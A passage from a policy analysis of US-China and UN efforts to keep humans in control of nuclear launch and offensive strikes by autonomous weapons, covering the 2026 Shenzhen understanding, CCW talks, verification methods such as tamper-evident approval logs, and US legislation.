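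The armed forces might instead handle a mistaken drone strike. ABC News reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and improving communication during them. China's one-page statement on this gave few details. Unless the governments decide which line to use, an American officer trying to explain a mistaken drone attack could lose time finding out whom to call. China might also not answer, as happened in 2023 after the balloon incident.

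### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The public evidence for an agreement on military AI comes mainly from an interview Bessent gave CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI, the talks' term for AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

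According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account contains nothing about military operations.

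Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the sentence on AI as Xi's own view of what they should do. Xi had made much the same appeal in September. Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's, since a rule that AI must always stay under human control would also cover major military operations. But it records no agreement on the subject, and no Chinese confirmation of Bessent's version has come to light since.

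A third description comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase is close to the idea of a shared baseline, but it does not specify any limit, and Xinhua did not use it. It also fits poorly with Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump may have meant to oppose rules for companies while accepting a limit on automated warfare, which would be consistent, but nobody has published a text that would show whether he did.

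In the September record, Beijing confirmed the hotline, softened the wording on Iran and avoided endorsing the name "super intelligence". So the presidents probably did discuss human control of military AI and found no disagreement, as Bessent claimed, but the limit on "major" operations may be an American summary that China would word differently. Bessent also had a reason to make the result sound firm, since the interview presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

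| Meeting | What it produced on AI | Do the two accounts match? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Political commitment in each side's published account |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue | Both sides later took part in it | Plan for talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Yes, apart from the name "super intelligence" | Political commitment in each side's published account |
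| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | No, China reported only Xi's appeal for human control | An American official's spoken account |

None of these is a treaty. States can bind themselves by spoken agreement if they clearly intend to, but there is no evidence that Trump and Xi intended to. Earlier agreements between rivals suggest that legal form matters little. However, the Shenzhen understanding has no wording published by both governments, as the Lima statement does.

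### What the Shenzhen words would allow

Bessent's three wordings differ in meaning. The table shows how each would apply to three cases, assuming China accepted the words as Bessent gave them.

| Bessent's wording | A drone searches an area and sinks a patrol boat that nobody chose | A ship's gun fires automatically while a sailor watches | A president orders an invasion and drones pick their own targets |
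|---|---|---|---|
| Humans "always" involved in "any military decisions" AI makes | Forbidden, unless choosing the area counts as involvement | Allowed, if watching counts as involvement | Forbidden, unless the president's order counts |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear, because the "action" could be the whole invasion or each attack |
| No major operation "launched" without a human | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

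The first wording could nearly match the red line on offensive strikes, and might go beyond it by also covering defence. The last wording is little more than a promise that a computer will not start a war by itself. Headlines about the understanding mostly followed the broad version, while Bessent emphasised the narrow one in his sentence about competition.

The result in every row depends on what "involved" means. A person could be involved by approving each target, watching a screen with a stop button, choosing the area that a drone searches or signing the order for a campaign. American policy already describes appropriate judgement as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon. If the United States reads the Shenzhen understanding in the same way, it would not have to change any weapon or procedure. China could likewise treat a commander's general order as involvement.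 Both countries would then comply immediately without making a mistaken strike any less likely.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima. A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so both commitments cover it. An officer who could watch an AI system order a nuclear launch but had no power to stop it might count as involved, but would not count as controlling the decision. If officials treated Shenzhen as the newer and fuller version of the Lima statement, the rule on nuclear weapons would become looser. They could prevent this by stating that Shenzhen adds to Lima and does not replace it.

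The term "super intelligence" creates another gap. Trump's administration uses it for AI in general, but AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine much more capable than people at almost everything. BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi discussed the topic without defining it. Under the researchers' definition, a rule about superintelligence would not cover the cheap computer modules in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, or almost any other autonomous weapon now in use. The American documents make it fairly clear that the administration does not mean the term this way, but a later government could adopt the narrower definition if it were convenient.

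The presidents could easily repair much of this by applying the phrase they already share, "human control over the decision", to offensive strikes as well as nuclear weapons. The phrase is stronger than "involved", and Xi already uses similar language. They would still have to settle whether "the decision" means each attack or the whole operation. Members of the Track II dialogue have done more work on that question than either government has published.

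### How supporters and sceptics see it

Chinese commentators have mostly welcomed the agreements of 2026. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio, in remarks carried by China Youth Online, that dialogue between the two leading AI powers would help keep the technology under human control and could give direction to global talks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September agreements' emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Those agreements create such contacts, but the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, does not.

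The political setting is a better argument for taking Shenzhen seriously. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips rented in foreign data centres. In the same interview as the announcement, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump opposed AI regulation in general. If the two governments could still find common ground on keeping people in charge of major military operations, then this limit does not depend on friendly relations or a shared enthusiasm for rules, as supporters of a shared baseline have been claiming.

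Sceptics can reply that the leaders agreed because the limit required them to give up nothing. The text supports this view. Neither government has said that it will cancel a weapon, change an order or open anything to inspection, and Udinmwen found no explanation from either side of how the limit would operate. A promise without concessions can still be useful for nuclear launch, but it is much less useful for conventional strikes. A Chinese admiral deciding whether to let drones attack without approval will want to know what American drones do, and an interview on CNBC does not provide that information.

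The two governments may also want different things from the process. In an exchange published by Sputnik's Chinese service, a reporter told the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September that China had long favoured broad multilateral rules, whereas the new channel looked like the narrower American approach of safety warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and was also willing to talk to Washington. Beijing may therefore be reluctant to present a bilateral understanding as a rule for armed forces, even one it has no objection to. Such reluctance would explain its silence about military operations after Shenzhen just as well as a disagreement would.

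The next chance to clear this up is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be the presidents' fourth meeting of the year. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend (*Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Tariffs and the trade truce are likely to take up much of the meeting, according to AsiaOne. A sentence on military AI that appeared in both governments' accounts, as in Lima, would take the presidents little time and remove the main doubt about whether China agreed to anything in Shenzhen.

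## Votes and negotiations at the United Nations

The United Nations has considered both red lines, but in different forums. The General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, took up AI in nuclear command in 2025. Autonomous weapons are handled mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties have discussed them in Geneva since 2014.

### Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command

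On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, is not legally binding. It demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of these systems, whether or not they use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies affirming that command systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Under the resolution, they should also voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out these policies, as far as national security allows.

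Unlike the Lima statement, the resolution also covers the software that filters missile warnings and the links that carry orders. It calls for human oversight but does not call on states to keep AI out of any of these systems. RSIS points out that states still have to work out what qualifies as oversight. A government could argue that it is enough to have an officer who can monitor the system and switch it off.

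The phrase "nuclear-weapon States" leaves another loophole. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, it means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that the request to publish does not apply to them.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

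RSIS summarises the reasons the governments gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. They were right about the text, which mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. However, a demand for human oversight would not stop anyone from using AI to reduce false alarms. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside NC3 and how much nuclear states differ in managing these systems and in what they disclose.

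None of these is an objection to human control itself, which several of the governments had already promised. Britain, France and the United States made that commitment in a joint paper for the NPT's 2022 review conference, in much the same words as the American posture review of that year. Resolution 80/23 takes note of this policy but attributes it only to Britain and France. The only American commitment it mentions is the narrower one made in Lima, which it also attributes to China. Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to which the resolution attributes no such commitment.

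RSIS suggests that the nuclear states were guarding against new expectations about their behaviour, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The Indian think tank ORF likewise thinks, in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), that they wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. This is plausible, because a government that words its own pledge can decide what the pledge means, whereas resolution 80/23 would let 118 states without nuclear weapons ask how it runs its command system.

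The NPT review conference in spring 2026, which all five recognised nuclear powers attended, was another chance to agree on wording about AI. It failed, as the previous two had, so its members adopted no common language on the subject. Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. This gives supporters a regular occasion to press the nuclear states, but does not oblige those states to answer.

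### What the draft on autonomous weapons would ban

The CCW's parties gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to write the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for the group's last two sessions. The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, in a set of guidelines or in no instrument at all.

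The experts' draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, for example because nobody can direct them at soldiers and away from civilians. It would regulate all the others. Versions from before the final session required human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, and suggested limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on where and how long it may operate.

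The next table compares this approach with the strict version of the proposed red line on offensive strikes, which requires a person to approve each attack. The middle column is an interpretation of how the draft would probably apply.

| Weapon | Two-tier draft | Strict red line |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that attacks anyone it detects in a town | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A Harpy searching for radars far from any civilians | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Prohibited |
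| A drone that finds and sinks a warship on the open sea | Allowed, with similar limits | Prohibited |
| A ship's gun that shoots down a missile | Allowed | Allowed |

The two approaches differ most over the drone at sea, which could comply with humanitarian law and still start a war. A treaty based on the draft could therefore save many lives but do little to prevent a mistaken attack by one rival state on another.

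Many supporters of a treaty want the first tier to ban more weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control. Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons harmful to civilians, considers a ban on autonomous weapons that target people critical but did not expect the experts to add one soon.

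### The cuts of September 2026

The experts met for the last time in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington also formally asked at least six governments for their support on the text. Le Poidevin added that delegates were still arguing over the word "lethality" and a section on human judgement and control.

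The experts reached consensus overnight. The most detailed account of what they cut is a Washington Post report, summarised by Xinhua, that relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted on the last day. These included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The changes came in a closed session, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and the smaller delegations could not keep up.

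Xinhua had an interest in repeating a story about American obstruction, and its summary omits what China's diplomats did that day. But other sources support its main point. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Before the cuts, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to keep provisions that would make these weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

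The final text still describes what an autonomous weapon is and restricts any that cannot comply with the law. It also affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement, which is more than the United States and Russia had accepted in some earlier rounds. But without a rule on reviewing targets, each state can decide what this control involves.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties then had to decide what to do with the text at their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on a treaty. In a video message, he asked delegates to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations.

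They had a majority behind them, though its size depends on which position is counted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument. During the conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the figure at 98, which Jurist describes as including states merely open to negotiating one. Fewer states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 such CCW parties in August, and by early September the number had reached 70, more than half of the 128 parties.

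The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision that the majority supports, even on procedure. On the opening day of the talks, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The CCW did produce the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but that ban required armies to give up very little.

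The United States had proposed in a working paper on 4 November that the experts work for five more years on a non-binding instrument (quoted at length in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that states could adopt and update such rules faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians.

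The argument about speed is partly convincing, because a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify, but it is weaker coming from a government that wanted five more years to write guidelines. The argument about ratification applies to every arms treaty, including those the United States has joined.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding. Treaty supporters got a shorter deadline than the United States had proposed and a mandate to draft a full instrument, but not a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Any party will be able to block a treaty again in 2028.

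The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

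Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and adopt it by majority vote. States did something similar with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after the CCW failed to agree on a full ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but it still changed the practice of many armies. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same, though it would not give rival states a shared baseline unless they signed it.

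### Where the main states stand

In December 2025 the Assembly also voted on two broader AI resolutions. Resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations" and passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, mostly arranged informal talks in Geneva and passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The UN's summary lists only the states that voted against or abstained, so the table cannot distinguish votes in favour from absences.

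| State | Nuclear command (80/23) | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | Military AI (80/58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain, France | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | For or absent |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |

Support for regulating autonomous weapons has changed little. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, one fewer than the year before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

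Russia is the most consistent opponent. It holds that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and in a 2024 paper it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Russian opposition weakened the November outcome. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use or test such weapons, so any early limit would immediately affect its forces.

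India, like the United States and Russia, prefers guidelines to a treaty, according to Le Poidevin. India told the Assembly in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential in military uses of AI. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the next few years, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons. But ORF also argues that India, with China and Pakistan as nuclear-armed neighbours, must avoid "doctrinal rigidity" while AI spreads on the battlefield. India may therefore find the nuclear limit easier to accept than one on drones.

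China's position is less clear. It has called for a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons since 2018, yet it abstained on resolution 80/57. Reuters and Associated Press reports on the November conference name the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and Reuters also names Israel, but neither names China. This does not show that China supported a treaty, because when decisions require consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet and let others block it.

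China behaved similarly at the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, held outside the UN. Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, said that weapons must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role. But China and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration, which only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. According to a summary by Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance and wanted room to develop its own military AI. The last reason would apply equally to a UN treaty.

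### Why Washington opposed binding rules in the week of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen understanding on 19 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate for a treaty. The two American positions look contradictory, and several explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that the United States objects to the United Nations as a place to make rules about AI. Its votes in the General Assembly support this. It voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but against Resolution 80/58 in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The burden of complying cannot have been the reason, because Resolution 80/58 did little more than arrange three days of talks. In Geneva,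 however, the United States lobbied other governments over the draft and offered to keep working in the CCW until 2031, which it would hardly have done if it rejected the forum itself. It also stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, even though that was not a UN text.

Another possible explanation is that the United States objects to the parts of the UN text that don't concern human control. The draft covered ethics, bias, reliability and the tracing of errors, and it would have applied to every autonomous weapon, including the smallest drones. The Shenzhen understanding, as US officials describe it, concerns only major operations. A government could consistently promise that a person will make any decision to start a war while refusing to let other countries write the specifications for its drones. The deletions fit this explanation well, since most of them were unrelated to who decides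 to attack.

The United States itself emphasises legal form as its reason. In its working paper it asked for a non-binding instrument, and the Shenzhen understanding is not binding either, so it has been consistent on this point. But legal form cannot fully explain what happened in September, because the text that American diplomats cut down was already non-binding. They may have been guarding against the same words later going into a treaty, a normal precaution for any negotiator.

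The remaining explanation, that the United States objects to the limit itself, is more plausible for some limits than for others. Nothing in the public record suggests that it wants software to start a major war. But it reportedly had a clause removed that would have required people to review AI-selected targets before an attack, and it sought flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text. Those actions are difficult to reconcile with support for a person approving each strike.

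Events at the Pentagon support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Post report that Xinhua summarised. The existing version, from 2023, contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. By late September the government had not published a new one. If the new version keeps the requirement for human judgement, the cuts in Geneva were probably about who writes the rules. Dropping the requirement would mean that the United States was protecting a freedom it intended to use.

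The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. The United States voted as it did in the Assembly because it dislikes global rule-making, while the cuts in Geneva owe more to its wish to keep individual weapons free of detailed requirements. It could accept the limit agreed with Xi in Shenzhen because that limit involved neither global rules nor detailed requirements for individual weapons. The American position is therefore less contradictory than it looks, but only because the Shenzhen limit is much narrower than the red line on offensive strikes.

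When the experts resume in 2027, a delegation could test the US and Chinese positions by proposing a single non-binding sentence stating that no state will launch a major military operation without a human decision. The United States could not object to its legal force or to any surrounding clauses, and US officials have already described almost the same rule as agreed. If the United States still refused, its objection would have to be to the forum or to the limit itself. China would have to say publicly whether it accepts the rule that Bessent attributed to both presidents.

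## How compliance could be checked and enforced

An agreement requiring human approval of strikes would regulate a drone setting that a software update can change overnight. Nuclear command is even harder to inspect. To confirm that a person gives the launch order, inspectors would have to see how the order travels from the leader to the missiles, and a rival could use that knowledge to block the order.

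Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding includes a way to check compliance. In Breaking Defense, Stokes, Scharre and Wallin urged Trump and Xi to have their officials work out how to implement and verify the nuclear pledge, but did not suggest a method.

Most research on verifying AI agreements does not address the two red lines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, covers rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines, among other things, limits on the bandwidth of the links between chips. These limits make it hard to join thousands of chips to train a large model, but they would not affect a drone that runs on one cheap computer module. Methods for verifying the red lines have to come mainly from older arms control and from computer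 security.

### What officers could show each other

The easiest method is for American and Chinese officers to tell each other what steps come between an order and a strike, and which of them need a person. This would reveal any disagreement over what counts as approval. It would expose few secrets if the officers left out names, codes and places, though even the time each step takes could help an enemy who hoped to strike before anyone ordered retaliation. But a government could lie, or describe its peacetime rule and leave out a wartime exception.

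The talks also need the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts to the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Perry World House suggests a partial way around military secrecy. Much of the technology comes from companies, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public, and an agreement can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. Two governments could promise to test their targeting software to a published standard without showing each other the software. That would help with reliability but would not address who approves an attack.

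Rival states could also send officers to observe each other's exercises. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European states, the United States and the Soviet Union invited observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops. Observers at a drone exercise could see whether crews ask for approval, and could ask the hosts to jam the radio link to find out whether the drone turns back. They would also learn about the drone's sensors, radio frequencies and tactics. The hosts could stage a compliant exercise and load different software the next day. But troops tend to fight the way they train, so a force that meant to attack without approval would have to practise that separately and in secret, which would cost money and mean that more people knew about it.

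Advance notice of tests would reveal less. Announcing a trial of uncrewed ships could stop a nearby navy from mistaking it for an attack, and would show roughly how fast a programme was moving. It would also help a rival position ships to spy on the trial. A government can easily evade the rule by testing targeting software in a simulator or announcing an autonomous drone as an ordinary one. Tests of nuclear command software take place indoors, so outsiders would not know if a government failed to announce one.

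### Records of approval

After a mistaken strike, the most useful evidence would be a record showing whether a person approved it. A government could forge one afterwards, so the record has to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected. The mathematics already exists, and web browsers use it to check security certificates. Applied to weapons, it could work like this:

1. When an officer approves a target, the console stores the time, the sensor image, the software version and the officer's digital signature. It adds a random number so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error.
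2. A program turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone altered the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. At the end of the day, the program combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains.
4. The government sends that hash to its rival or to a neutral country.
5. If a strike goes wrong, the government hands over the record of that strike and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the day's hash. If the result matches, the record already existed on that day and nobody has changed it since.

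On a day with 1,000 strikes, the last step takes about ten extra hashes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The other 999 records stay secret, but the rival sees one image, which shows how good the sensor is, and learns how long the officer took to decide.

A state that wanted to cheat could give its officers' signing keys to a computer that approved every request. Approvals that all took half a second would look suspicious, but a programmer could add a delay. The state could also leave strikes out of the log, although a victim that had wreckage could ask for the missing record. The largest gap concerns drones that lose their radio link, because they make the final choice of target on board and any record of it is usually destroyed with the drone. The log would then show only what the officer approved before take-off, which might be no more than an area.

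Armed forces have their own reasons to keep such records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft American law that would require autonomous weapons to record "target selection data and logic" and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The drafters intended the records for American commanders and testers, but a military that kept them could show one to a rival after an accident. Governments would also find it harder to pass off a deliberate strike as a malfunction, because the rival would ask to see the record.

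### A lock that needs a person

Engineers can also build the requirement into the weapon. The targeting computer aims, but a separate circuit blocks the firing signal until a person turns a key or sends a code. American nuclear weapons have had such coded locks since the early 1960s. American officials described the idea publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it.

Inspectors given a drone to examine could confirm that it does not fire without the key. They would also learn how the lock works, and perhaps how to jam it shut in a war. The owner could show them one model and build another, bypass the lock with a wire, or let a computer turn the key. Even a lock that works as claimed proves little if one turn of the key releases a drone to search for targets for six hours.

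*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends that states develop ways of inspecting hardware that are secure, affordable and protective of secrets. It also recommends setting up an incomplete verification system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. The advice concerns the specialised chips used to develop AI, but the part about starting early also applies to weapons. Exchanging one hash a day would cost almost nothing, and two rivals could begin before either had agreed to open any records.

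### What a rival can find out alone

States can check on one another without permission by using satellites, intercepting radio traffic, recruiting informants and collecting wreckage. Ukrainian investigators learned how Russian drones worked from missing antennas and the modules on board. If drones keep finding new targets where jamming has cut every link, they are almost certainly selecting them without human control. A counterattack within a second of the first shot also suggests autonomous targeting.

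A careful state could hide a violation by fitting a dummy antenna or programming a 20-second pause before each attack. To make an accusation believable, a government may have to reveal how sharp its satellite images are or whom it has recruited. Wreckage usually turns up only after the shooting has started. Intelligence agencies have even less evidence to examine on nuclear command, since the software sits in bunkers and an automatic launch system leaves no wreckage unless it launches.

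*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that researchers have explored many mechanisms but have worked out little about how to combine them so that each covers another's weaknesses without creating new ones. Some combinations look promising for drones. A lock could produce the signature recorded in the log, and wreckage could reveal a strike missing from the log. The lock would also create a new weakness, because a hacker who stole the officers' keys could forge approvals or stop a fleet from firing.

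### How much checking each line needs

Checks do not have to catch every violation. In the repeated game described earlier, one breach ended both sides' restraint for good, but that assumed the rival always noticed it. Let g be what a cheat gains in each round, L what it loses in each later round once the rival has noticed, w the chance that there is another round, and d the chance of being caught in any one round. Cheating does not pay if

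d × L × w ÷ (1 − w) ≥ g

The left side is the chance of being caught multiplied by everything the cheat can then expect to lose. With a loss of 3 per round, as in the earlier payoff table, the chance of being caught has to be at least:

| Chance of another round | If cheating gains 1 | If cheating gains 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 100% | No check is good enough |

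In a long peace, a 4% chance per round of detecting a violation is enough to deter cheating, and observed exercises and ordinary intelligence might well provide it. As war approaches, states give less weight to the future, so the checks have to be much better, but by then the observers have left. If each round also brought a 5% chance that one side wrongly accused the other, false accusations would end the arrangement after about 20 rounds on average, even if both sides complied. Tamper-evident records would help because an innocent state could use them to prove that an officer had approved the strike.

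For nuclear launch, g is zero or less for a state whose forces can survive an attack. The condition then holds even if d is zero, so this line arguably needs little checking. MacCarthy and Schonander go further and suggest the Lima statement as a model for later understandings in which neither side's restraint depends on the other's.

The claim is right about the launch decision as long as a government is confident that its forces would survive an attack. If it began to doubt that, it might change its mind without anyone outside knowing. Besides deterring cheating, checks could help to counter false suspicions in a crisis. American leaders who suspected that Chinese missiles were set to launch automatically might feel pressure to attack them early, even if the suspicion was wrong. Officers who had heard their Chinese counterparts explain the launch procedure would have some reason to doubt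 it. The claim does not extend to warning and decision-support software, which states do gain from using. A general staff may not know how much its own judgement has come to depend on such software, so it could hardly prove this to anyone else.

Every term of the formula is less favorable to compliance in conventional strike. Cheating brings a real advantage, which grows when the enemy jams radio links. The chance of being caught is low, and in a war the future is uncertain. Compliance is easier to sustain in peacetime encounters at sea or in the air, where the gain from cheating is small, the two forces will meet again soon, and both crews record the encounter.

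### American law on nuclear launch

Domestic legislation is another kind of evidence, because rivals can read it. The main American text is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its central sentence, under which AI should not compromise the operation of nuclear weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". That last phrase covers the crews who carry out an order, whom the Lima statement leaves out. It applies only once the president has decided, so it does not cover software that advised the president.

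Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop Section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI may still be used in early warning and strategic communications. Encode also writes that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, which is too strong. The section's official title, recorded in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, begins "Sense of Congress", a label Congress uses for opinions. The section creates no offence, sets no penalty and withholds no money, so a president who automated the launch crews would probably break no law by ignoring it. Its force is political, since an officer can cite it against a proposal and a senator can ask at a hearing why the Pentagon is departing from it.

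In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal 2027 that would turn the opinion into a prohibition. According to the Arms Control Association, it would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties first sought in 2023. The wording covers the decision, so it might not apply to software that fired the missiles on a president's valid order. A separate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would ban AI from executing a launch, which comes closer to protecting the crews' role.

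Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. Bill text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) counts any military use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", a category wide enough to include warning software.

The drafts are much softer on conventional weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's text would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", the flexible standard of Directive 3000.09. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. In the bill that Congress Docket summarises, the defense secretary could waive the limit on lethal force for up to a year at a time, but not the ban on nuclear launch. American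 legislators seem to have reached the same view of the two red lines that the strategic argument supports.

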